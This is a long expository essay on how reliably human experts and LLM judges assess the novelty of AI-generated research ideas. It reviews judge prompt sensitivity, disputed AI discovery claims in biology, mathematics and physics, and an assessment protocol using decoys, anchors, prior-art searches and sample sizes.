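One version of the instructions told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. A second version didn't mention the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. Switching to the second version changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and reduced its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Even if some of the labels were wrong, one of GPT-5.4's two verdicts on each of those pairs must also have been wrong.

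The same change mattered much less when both ideas in a pair were human. GPT-5.4's accuracy shifted by about 7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A researcher who tested both judges only on human papers would have thought GPT-5.4 was steadier and misjudged how it handled AI ideas.

With the researchers' standard instructions, which included a warning against giving credit for haphazard combinations of existing methods, Claude Opus 4.6 got only 21 of the 154 pairs wrong. Without the warning, every judge did worse on pairs with an AI idea, while results for human pairs mostly stayed the same. This fits the finding by Chen, Zhao and Cohan that language models propose combinations far more often than human researchers do. A judge that readily accepts combinations as new will overrate many of the models' ideas.

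Giving the judges abstracts of related papers helped some but not others. In one case, a judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing parts. In another case, the papers supplied did not contain the idea, so the judge called an ordinary mixture of known parts novel. A stronger judge with unlimited web searches still scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which had read only five abstracts per idea.

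This instability makes it hard to trust claims that one idea generator is more original than another. When the researchers used LLM judges to compare stronger and weaker generators, changing the instructions altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by as much as 29 percentage points.

### Empty sentences

Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave language models the meaningless sentences that Pennycook and colleagues had shown to people (*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave the sentences an average profundity rating of 3.70 out of 5, while people gave them 2.56.

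GPT-4 also overrated the motivational quotations and the mundane statements by similar amounts, which suggests that it was lenient in general more than especially prone to overrating empty sentences. Several other models overrated the empty sentences most. Asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. But when the instructions included one to three examples, GPT-4's ratings of empty sentences fell to about the human level, while its ratings of the other sentences did not change significantly. The examples therefore made GPT-4 better at distinguishing empty sentences from the others, as well as stricter.

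Training may have contributed to the leniency. Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people like. That version rated every kind of statement as more profound than the other did, but one pair of models is weak evidence of a general effect.

Newer models still respond to impressive wording. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain and added more and more technical jargon, bodily references and gloomy atmosphere. The models gave high marks for literary quality to versions that were almost complete nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. The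 philosopher Henry Shevlin doubted that people are so different from the models. The experiment tested ratings of literary quality rather than novelty, and a reader may enjoy the sound of a sentence without finding an idea in it.

Models can also miss depth that is there. In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) collected sentences that look like nonsense but have a hidden meaning, and found that models often took them for shallow nonsense.

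### Apophenia or a learned preference?

An LLM judge that over-reads should credit an idea with content missing from its text. RINoBench offers a rough check, because another model compared every argument about novelty with the text of the idea. Only 0.5% of GPT-5's arguments mentioned a feature that wasn't there. But GPT-5 listed almost twice as many new features as the reviewers had, so its usual mistake may be to count small differences that an expert would ignore. This evidence is indirect, because the checking model could over-read in the same way, and a judge's written reasons may not be what produced its score.

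A learned preference for certain wording is a simpler explanation for the high ratings of empty sentences. *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs* (Thomas, 2026) examined how a small model, Llama 3 8B, represents 600 profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements. The representations differed mainly by whether the language was abstract or concrete, and those of profound and pseudo-profound statements partly overlapped. A simple classifier could still separate all three kinds with 98% accuracy using the full representation. However, it may have learned to recognise the statements' source rather than their profundity, because the profound statements were quotations from famous authors, a template produced the pseudo-profound ones, and Claude helped write the rest.

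*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) proposes that the way models are trained leads them to produce kitschy writing, which people often rate highly even though it can seem hollow. If training also shapes how models judge ideas, the models used as judges could favor the same qualities that the models generating ideas tend to produce.

Such preferences can be partly corrected. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a judge given detailed definitions of several kinds of empty or misleading language agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases. When at least 80% of the raters agreed with each other, the judge always matched them. GPT-4's improvement after a few examples also suggests that a poor rating can reflect a misunderstanding of the task.

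Wording explains less about how language models judge research ideas. In RQ-Bench, a language model also worded the published questions, and the judges seemed to reward unusual detail, which their instructions arguably encouraged. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, GPT-5.4 changed its judgments on more than half of the pairs even though the wording of the ideas stayed the same.

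## Announced AI discoveries that were checked against the literature

Companies and scientists also announce AI discoveries, which anyone who knows the field can check. Three announcements from 2025 drew close scrutiny: a Google system's hypothesis about bacteria, a claim about unsolved mathematics problems, and a physics paper built on an idea from OpenAI's GPT-5. These cases are well known partly because people disputed them, so they can't show how often such claims fail.

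### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Many phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, use phages to spread but can build only the heads. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how cf-PICIs still reach different bacteria.

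Penadés's team put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language models that propose, assess and rank hypotheses. Its top answer was that cf-PICIs take tails from a variety of phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that this matched a mechanism the team had confirmed in experiments but not published. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask if it had access to his computer. The BBC, as quoted by Slashdot, reported in February 2025 that the hypothesis was unique to the team and had not appeared anywhere else.

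Part of the finding had already been published. New Scientist, in an article reposted by the forum user brianpeiris, reported that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails to spread, and that the system had received this paper. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the system had only Costa's research question, introduction and reference list, and that the team had withheld the new result because of a pending patent. The two accounts are compatible if the references included the 2023 paper.

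Penadés acknowledged to New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and he credited the system with putting them together. In remarks quoted in *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, he said that the system's other four hypotheses all made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, was more cautious. She told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge, but considered the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

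Knowing the answer can make a partial match look complete. In the abstract by Gottweis and colleagues, the matching hypothesis is that cf-PICIs "hijack diverse phage tails to expand their host range". A scientist who knows about the free-floating tails will probably read this as the whole mechanism. Someone who had read only the 2023 paper might imagine several phages infecting one cell and the element taking tails from each. The sentence fits both readings, so the first reader may credit the system with a detail that came from the laboratory. The full hypothesis may have been more specific than this summary. One way to check would be to show the full hypothesis to biologists who don't know the result and ask them where the tails come from.

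The BBC described the discovery even less specifically, as superbugs taking tails from different viruses. At that level of detail, the 2023 paper matches the unpublished result almost as well as the AI's hypothesis does.

A loose standard also makes a lucky match more likely. Suppose each of five independent hypotheses has a 5% chance of matching a known answer in detail and a 20% chance of matching it roughly. The chance that at least one matches is then 23% under the strict standard and 67% under the loose one. The match was the system's first choice, which is evidence in its favour because the scientists did not have to pick it out of a list.

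People who thought the whole idea was new were mostly unfamiliar with the prior art. That can't explain Penadés's reaction, since he had helped write the 2023 paper. He was impressed by the remaining step, from tails in the same cell to a wider range of tails and hosts. If the hypothesis clearly made that step, that part was new to the literature, and the team's experiments had already shown it to be right. Otherwise, he read too much into it. The New Scientist article suggests that the system may have succeeded because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the humans back. A reader can't tell from the correct hypothesis whether the system reasoned past that limitation or never noticed it.

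### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues about 1,000 of the unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. According to The Decoder, "open" on the site only meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

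The people who ran the searches knew they were looking for existing solutions. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when it pointed him to a solution for one of the problems. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used it to look for other lost solutions and found nine more. Sellke described the problems in his announcement as "listed as open", but Weil called them "previously unsolved" in his post.

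This is a clear case of unfamiliarity with prior art, but an odd one, because GPT-5 had just searched the literature and found that the solutions were old when Weil announced them as new. The mathematics was sound, and nobody had to read depth into it. The mistake was to treat a label on a website as proof that the solutions were new, and it was easier to miss because "found" can mean either "located" or "worked out".

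Some critics then overcorrected. Olson (2025) wrote in a newspaper column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". By Bloom's account, it had supplied references, as a literature search should. Such searches were also useful. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column since that October, mostly by finding old solutions but in many cases by combining known theorems into new or improved solutions.

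In May 2026, an OpenAI model did settle a famous open problem that Erdős had posed in 1946. It disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) cited a 2005 reference book that called the problem possibly the best known in its field. That is much stronger evidence that a problem is open than one person not having seen a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test with a fixed list of 68 problems, which Bloom chose from the 652 still listed as open. A model gets credit only for a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

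### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

The third dispute was about both whether an idea was new and whether it worked. The physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in Physics Letters B in 2025 and announced that it was probably the first paper in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI. He wrote in a companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that the idea "originated de novo from GPT-5". OpenAI's Greg Brockman publicised the claim. The journal had accepted the paper after peer review, but acceptance doesn't show how new the reviewers thought it was. The paper's acknowledgements mention AI mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

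In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which governs how a system changes, does not depend on the system's current state. Theories in which it does are called nonlinear. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether such theories can be compatible with relativity. Relativity lets observers slice spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and the choice of slicing should not affect any prediction. GPT-5 suggested using an older formalism, due to Tomonaga and Schwinger, in which one can push a slice forward slightly at a point x and then at a distant point y. The order should not matter:

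[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0.

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is the effect of a small push at x, and the brackets mean the difference between the two orders. Hsu worked out what this condition requires of a nonlinear theory.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim objected that the condition tests for something else. In Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, he compared three nonlinear Hamiltonians from Hsu's paper with linear versions of each:

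| What the Hamiltonian combines | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities at the same point | Passes | Passes |
| Quantities at different points at the same time | Fails | Fails |
| Quantities at different points, with a delay | Fails | Fails |

Making a theory nonlinear never changes the result. The condition detects Hamiltonians that are nonlocal, meaning that they link separate points.

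Oppenheim says that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the real problem 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins are always opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains the nonlinear term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is his particle's spin and ⟨Z⟩ is its average value in the current state. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term becomes −λZ. Her measurement has instantly changed the law governing Bob's particle, however far away it is. The condition can't detect this because it doesn't account for linked particles or measurement.

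Under Hsu's paper, this kind of theory passes only if operations at distant points still commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would destroy this property. But one of his main arguments shows only that the property "need not hold at later times", not that it fails, whereas in the abstract he described nonlinear changes as "leading to violation" of the condition. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), Lajos Diósi calculated that for local nonlinear theories the property survives and the condition holds.

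Oppenheim considers local nonlinear theories incompatible with relativity. Diósi agrees that they allow faster-than-light signals but argues that their equations still give the same results for every slicing of spacetime. Both critics reject Hsu's argument that such theories fail the condition, and *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026), a later physics paper, treats Hsu's analysis as rebutted.

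Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He accepted that the older results may show how hard it is to make quantum mechanics nonlinear, but thought the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory because researchers still propose nonlinear models. He pointed to one by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, which they believe escapes the older objection. He suggested that the new condition might be "more powerful than you think", because the model fails it. Oppenheim answers in his paper that the older objection rules out that model too.

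A third physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, took a position between them. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, he called the central idea neat and apparently new, and thought that ruling out the Kaplan–Rajendran model could be its most important result. But he agreed that the condition could not detect every faulty theory, and he pointed out that GPT-5 had missed a 1994 result that casts doubt on the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism itself. Hsu replied that the 1994 problem arises over large changes of slice, while his condition concerns very small ones.

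The best explanation of this case is that the idea may well be new, but people who mistook a test for nonlocality for a test for nonlinearity read too much into it. Oppenheim himself first objected that the paper was unnecessary and wrote that he had no reason to believe it was wrong. He found the more serious problem only on closer inspection and added it to his post in an update. Unfamiliarity with prior art does not explain the case well, because Hsu cited Gisin and Polchinski. The AI proposal from 2024, by contrast, passed expert review with a renamed method and without mentioning its closest source.

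Hsu had used some models to check others' output for errors. That may not have helped much here, since Oppenheim found that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since surpassed, missed the flaw until he prompted them. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that Hsu himself had warned of the danger, comparing AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

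Human physicists make the same kind of mistake. In the comments on Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Sabine Hossenfelder objected to calling the paper nonsense. She roughly estimated that 90% of papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics confuse different terms, such as nonlocality and nonlinearity.

### A problem that was open beforehand

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture left much less to a reader's judgement. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, holds roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than when they are most focused. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and had a version checked in Lean the next day, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*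 (杨, 2026).

The evidence that the local smoothing conjecture was open is much stronger than a label on a website. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, another central problem in the field, in every dimension. Mathematicians settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025, and an older published proof of local smoothing would have made their work unnecessary.

The conjecture also fixed in advance what would count as success, so nobody could decide after seeing the answer which details mattered, as can happen when a scientist compares a hypothesis with a result they already know. Checking the proof in Lean then meant that readers couldn't fill gaps generously, because the program accepts a step only if it follows from the ones before it. A completed Lean proof therefore can't leave its crucial step as an instruction to "develop a method", as one written AI proposal from 2024 did.

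A Lean check establishes a statement as written in Lean, so a mathematician still has to confirm that it matches the statement people care about. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) raised this point in *On mass-produced math* about an earlier OpenAI release of results on 372 problems, 42% of which came with complete Lean proofs. Comparing two statements is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and it leaves less room for imagination than judging whether a proposal is promising.

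The depth of the proof is still a matter of judgement. It relies on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which could turn out to be a widely useful technique or a trick that works once. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still need to turn into understanding. A mathematician doing that work could see more depth in the method than it has, but the theorem would still be true.

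## How to assess ideas without crediting depth they lack

Few research ideas come with a theorem that a computer can check, so somebody usually has to read and judge them. Those judgments will always contain some error, but the organisers of an assessment can find out how large the errors are and where they come from. Most ways of doing this take far less work than carrying out the research.

### How much one person's score varies

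A score can change even when the idea, the wording and the rater stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every researcher rated six AI ideas related to their field and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same in both rounds, which the researchers did not know in advance. They scored overall quality from 0 to 10 and eight narrower qualities, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

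The two overall scores for the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59. This statistic is 1 when everyone repeats their score exactly and about 0 when the first score does not help predict the second. Originality scores were about as repeatable (0.60 on a similar measure), but clarity scores were much less so (0.28).

Zhang and colleagues estimated that the error in a single overall score has a standard deviation of 1.585 points. A change between two scores contains two such errors, which makes its standard deviation √2 times as large. Error alone will keep the change within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, so the smallest reliable change is

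1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points.

A scientist who gives an idea a 4 in March and an 8 in April may not have changed their mind, because the difference is below the 4.4-point threshold for one person. Averages vary much less, so the threshold for the average change among 63 people is 4.4/√63, or about 0.55 points.

Having a rater score the same idea twice measures only noise in the ratings, because a rater who fills a gap in the idea the same way each time will give it the same inflated score.

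Agreement between different people is lower. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, report that when they split the reviewers from the 2024 blind comparison into halves, the two halves' novelty scores correlated at only 0.26. Half a panel is less reliable than a whole one, and adjusting for this raises the figure to 0.42. The standard formula for the reliability of k reviewers is

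reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one reviewer. The 2024 ideas had about 2.3 reviews each, which makes r about 0.24. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would then take about 13 reviewers per idea. At the $25 that Si and colleagues paid for a review, that is $325, slightly more than they paid a researcher to write an idea.

### An apparent gain that disappeared

The repeated idea in the Duke study also served as an anchor, a fixed item that shows whether raters' standards have changed. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to the faculty members' first-round scores. The judge then chose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six.

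Its choices scored 0.29 points higher than the first-round ideas, but the score of the published idea, which served as an anchor, rose by 0.44 points even though the idea had not changed. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change on the published idea from that person's change on the AI ideas, which turned the gain of 0.29 into a loss of 0.16. Without the anchor, the tuning would have looked modestly successful.

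The tuning may still have produced a real improvement of a few tenths of a point, since the 95% confidence interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45. Much of that uncertainty comes from the anchor, because each person rated only one repeated idea. The rise of 0.44 could even be noise (p = 0.12). In a separate group of 24 researchers who rated all seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13 on average. If that figure is closer to the usual drift, about half of the apparent gain would remain after the correction.

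The correction also assumes that raters' standards shift equally for published and AI ideas. A rater who has grown tired of AI ideas might mark them down and, by contrast, rate the published one higher. Using several anchors, including some AI ideas, would reduce both problems. Four anchors per person would roughly halve the error in the correction but lengthen the survey, which originally took 20 to 30 minutes for seven short ideas.

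### A protocol and its costs

An anchor only detects changing standards. The other errors need their own checks, which fit into one assessment:

| Step | Error it catches | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match length and format | Credit for presentation | An organiser's time to check each rewrite |
| Ask raters to guess the source | Bias for or against AI | Under a minute per review |
| Include quick and published human ideas | An unrepresentative comparison | $300 per quick idea; little for published ones |
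| Mix in decoys | Over-reading and unfamiliarity with earlier work | $25 per review of a decoy |
| Restate the mechanism before scoring | Over-reading | About five minutes per review |
| Search for prior art for a fixed time | Unfamiliarity with earlier work | About $50 per idea for one hour |
| Predict the result | Credit for imagined results | A few minutes per review |
| Repeat anchor ideas in every round | Changing standards | One extra review per anchor, rater and round |
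| Execute a random subset | Faults that a proposal hides | About $2,660 per idea with human researchers |

The prices for ideas, reviews and searches come from the 2024 rates, and the price for execution is based on the pay and average hours in the 2025 study. The times for restating and predicting are estimates.

### Making the ideas comparable

Style normalisation in 2024 left the AI proposals about a third longer than the human ones. A fixed word limit for each part of the proposal would remove most of that difference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LigBench* that LLM judges tend to favour more detailed ideas, even over shorter, more innovative ones. They therefore have a language model rewrite every idea in four parts: its main target, core breakthrough, innovative methods and experimental design.

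Such a template can itself add depth that a proposal lacks, because a space for a "core breakthrough" can lead the model to write one even if the original has none. The rater would have no way of knowing. To guard against this, *IdeaTaste* instructs the model that summarises each document to write "None" where the abstract supplies nothing, and never to "repair, sharpen, or complete" the work. The model must also replace coined names with plain descriptions and leave out the results. These are good rules for any assessment, because they keep gaps visible so that raters can mark them down. An organiser should still compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals, since a model may not follow the rules.

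After submitting their scores, raters should guess whether each idea came from a person or a machine. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers called 86% of AI proposals and 39% of papers AI-generated, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.4. They could tell the two apart fairly well but leaned towards answering "AI". They saw each document's title and abstract alongside the summary, which may have made removing names less effective.

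If raters' true accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing, the check needs about 194 guesses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking every rater about every idea will usually provide that many.

If raters can identify the source, a study can assign labels at random to a few extra ideas and see how much the label changes the score. This is safer than comparing the AI ideas that raters recognised with those they took for human work, because people may call an idea AI-generated when they think it is bad. One reviewer in *IdeaTaste* gave a real 2026 paper 25 out of 100 and guessed that it was AI-generated, while another gave an AI proposal 75 and took it for a human paper.

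Whether AI ideas outscore human ideas can depend on which human ideas are used for comparison. In a 2024 study, most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and the AI ideas scored higher for novelty. In a study at Duke, published ideas scored much higher than AI ideas for overall quality. The two studies also differ in other ways, but an assessment that includes both kinds of human idea can show where AI ideas fall between a colleague's quick suggestion and work that passed peer review.

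Published ideas have some unfair advantages because their authors already know what worked and raters may have read the paper. Organisers can reduce the first advantage by removing results from the text. To address the second, they can ask raters whether they had met each idea or its source paper before, a question that the 48 expert raters in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) answered. Organisers can then repeat the analysis without the ratings from people who answered yes.

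### Decoys

The organisers know what each decoy contains, so any further depth that raters see in it is an error. One kind of decoy is a renamed method, which is an old technique with new terms and a new motivation. Raters who call it new either don't know the earlier work or haven't recognised it. Another kind is a mismatched proposal, which pairs a real problem with a method that can't solve it. Raters who find it promising have probably imagined a connection between the two.

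A good mismatch between problem and method has to sound reasonable. Suppose a proposal tries to stop language models from stating outdated facts by asking the model the same question ten times and keeping the most common answer. The problem and the method are both familiar and sensible. But a model that learned an outdated fact will usually repeat it, so the most common answer will often be outdated. A rater should notice this when working through the steps, but may miss it when reading for a general impression.

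No published study appears to have given expert raters sham or shuffled research ideas in this way. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether experts see depth that is not there, and it would be inexpensive. If 50 experts each rated two renamed methods, two mismatched proposals and two ideas known to be new, the 300 reviews would cost $7,500 at the 2024 rate. If they called 30% of the renamed methods new, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 9 percentage points either side, or somewhat more if many experts rated the same few renamed methods.

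*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent. Three final-year computer science undergraduates compared pairs of AI proposals, and hidden among these were four pairs in which one proposal came from a crude keyword template. The students spotted the crude proposal in 11 of 12 judgments. This is mildly encouraging, but the students were not experts and the template was not designed to fool anyone.

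It also illustrates the objection that raters may find decoys too easy to spot. If they do, a low error rate on decoys is weak evidence of how they handle subtler cases. Varying the decoys' difficulty addresses this. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* tested automated novelty checks on recent conference papers disguised at four levels. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, and the next paraphrased the text. The third gave the work a different motivation, reordered its contributions and removed the method's name. The heaviest rebuilt the argument from another theoretical starting point. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a disguised version could also appear in the original.

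Human raters could see the same range of disguises, with results reported for each level. Heavily disguising an old idea may turn it into a slightly new one, so someone who knows the original should confirm that each decoy still has the same method.

Organisers of a decoy study can also ask raters whether they noticed the deception. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), researchers hid the purpose of an experiment from 108 participants who reviewed a paper. Before revealing the purpose, they asked participants whether they had suspected a deception and, if so, what they thought the study was about. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who had worked it out. In a decoy study, it would be better to keep these raters and report their results separately, because the most careful readers may be the ones who notice.

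Another objection is that raters who suspect a trick will become stricter. They might, but decoys alone would not reveal it, because a rater who rejected everything would get every decoy right. The set includes known new ideas for this reason. If suspicious raters reject more decoys but also more of the new ideas, they have become stricter and may be no better at telling the two apart. Organisers can test this by telling a random half of the raters that the set contains decoys.

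Ideas known to be new are harder to obtain than old ones. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* generated 3,000 proposals from papers at a 2025 conference. It kept the 400 that had at least one contribution later papers went on to make and none that appeared in the closest earlier papers. A language model made these judgments after reading only eight papers from each period, so a human expert should check any that an assessment relies on.

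Decoys can also be paired to separate the effects of content and style. To test an LLM judge, Wang and colleagues made two altered copies of a proposal. One had a subtle defect, such as a measurement that could not settle the question, and the other had a harmless rewrite of the same passage. The judge called every comparison between the original and the harmless rewrite a tie, but preferred the original to the defective copy 62% of the time. Human raters who did the same would be responding to the defect, but if they preferred the original to both copies, that would suggest they were responding to the wording.

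### Restating the mechanism

Before scoring a proposal, each rater should explain in two or three plain sentences how the method would work, without using any name the proposal invented. Another person then marks each step in the explanation as present in the proposal or missing from it. Steps that the rater added are direct evidence of over-reading. For example, the AI proposal Differential Confidence Mapping left its crucial correction step as an instruction to "develop a method", so a rater would have had to leave that step blank or visibly invent it.

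Asking raters to explain an idea before they score it could make their scores more accurate. In experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, laypeople gave lower ratings to circular jargon after trying to explain it, but nobody has shown the same for experts who rate research ideas. Artiles and colleagues used a rating form that required a short summary and at least 45 seconds of reading, but they did not compare its scores with those from a form without these requirements.

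Restating an idea could backfire if a rater works out a good version of it and then scores that version. Raters should therefore list the missing steps separately and score only what the text contains. They could also give a second score that assumes someone fills the gaps well. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the idea's promise depends on work not yet done.

Giving raters example answers is a more common way to improve scoring. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* with 72 people who had science or engineering degrees. They rated the originality of students' solutions to practical problems, such as how to improve access to clean water. About half first saw three solutions to the same problem, with low, middling and high scores.

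The examples did not make the participants significantly more accurate. Their ratings correlated with those of trained experts at 0.47 with examples and 0.44 without. But the examples did change the kind of solution participants considered original. With examples, originality scores depended less on how far a solution was from everyday ideas and seemed to depend more on how clever it was, although the second change was not significant on its own. Participants without examples made more comparisons in their written explanations, perhaps because they had to search their memory for something similar.

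That shift could be unhelpful for research ideas, because novelty depends on a comparison with earlier work, whereas a rater can find an idea clever without knowing any earlier work. Examples may still help raters use the scale consistently. Every rater should see the same examples, including an elaborate proposal with a low score. Seeing examples improved GPT-4's ratings of meaningless sentences, but it may not help human raters.

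### A timed search for prior art

Raters should score each idea's novelty from memory, then search for earlier work for a fixed time and score it again. The drop in score estimates how much of the first score came from unfamiliarity with earlier work. Human and AI ideas should get the same search time; Gupta and Pruthi's search for copied ideas left out the human ones. An hour is a reasonable limit, since their experts often needed more than that for one document. The organisers should report the limit, because "no source found in an hour" is a weaker claim than "new".

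The plain restatement also helps here, because it gives raters search terms that are not unique to the proposal. For Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification, a search for ways to judge an answer by its similarity to a model's other answers would have been much more likely to find related work than a search for "resonance graph". Raters should also check the papers that the idea generator retrieved.

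A serious objection is that such a search leads raters to undervalue useful recombination. Much good research joins known parts, and a searcher who finds each part may wrongly conclude that the whole is old. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* avoids this by defining an idea as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from every paper found, if it combines these in a unique way, or if it applies them in a new area. Agreement between two of the researchers was 0.68 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when they used this definition, chose between two verdicts and followed a rule to use only the supplied papers. It had been 0.64 in an earlier round with three verdicts and no such rule.

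That definition of novelty may be too generous, because it would include a proposal that tests an old method in a new way and almost any unusual pairing of topics. It is more informative to judge each part and then ask what the combination does that the parts could not do separately. If the proposal doesn't identify anything, the combination is new but may have no depth.

Judging the parts separately also protects good ideas. In another test for *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, a language model added the main contribution of an existing paper to each of 100 ideas that the researchers had classed as novel. An automated check that assessed every claim separately kept 91 of these mixed proposals, while the strongest existing check kept 76. The claim-by-claim check also caught 97% of the disguised papers. However, it had to find each source among at most 20 papers, which is far easier than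 searching the whole literature.

### Predicting the result

Reviewers of the 2024 ideas often imagined a successful experiment and gave credit for it. Organisers could make that assumption visible by asking reviewers for the percentage chance that the method will beat the best existing one on a named test. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers chose from five ranges, from under 10% to over 70%. If someone later runs the experiments, the organisers can compare the predictions with the outcomes and see whether reviewers were more optimistic about one group of ideas.

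The proposal should also make a prediction. Wang and colleagues required each proposal to include the smallest test that could settle its claim, the measurement that would decide it, and the results that would support or refute it. One proposal that did well was designed to test whether having a model reason over retrieved documents helps more than retrieving more of them. It compared the two methods with equal amounts of retrieved text, counted unsupported claims, and stated in advance which outcome would count against the idea.

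Naming a result that would refute the idea is a minimum requirement and does little to distinguish good proposals from mediocre ones. Adding such a result did not make the LLM judge prefer a proposal, and the three students gave winning and losing proposals similar scores on this criterion. But a vague proposal may fail this requirement, since nobody can say what would refute a mechanism that the text never describes.

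### Executing a random subset

Execution takes the most resources of any step, but only it can reveal faults no reader could have seen. The organisers should randomly choose which ideas to execute, because regression to the mean would lower the scores of ideas chosen for their high ratings.

When the finished projects go to reviewers, a new panel should also rescore the original proposals and the anchors, which was not done in the 2025 execution study. Any drop in the proposals' scores would come from noise or changing standards, so only a larger drop for the finished projects would need another explanation.

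AI agents can now carry out many computational ideas for much less than a human researcher costs, but they may change an idea while carrying it out. Each project should come with a list of the steps that the agent or researcher had to add. The list is also a good check on the raters' restatements, because if several raters described a step that the researcher had to invent, that step was never in the proposal.

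### How many ideas are enough

The number of ideas depends on the size of the difference that the assessment needs to detect. In 2024, the ideas' average novelty scores had standard deviations of 1.26 for the human group and 1.39 for the AI group, or about 1.33 when combined, according to Si and colleagues. For two groups of equal size, the number of ideas in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference².

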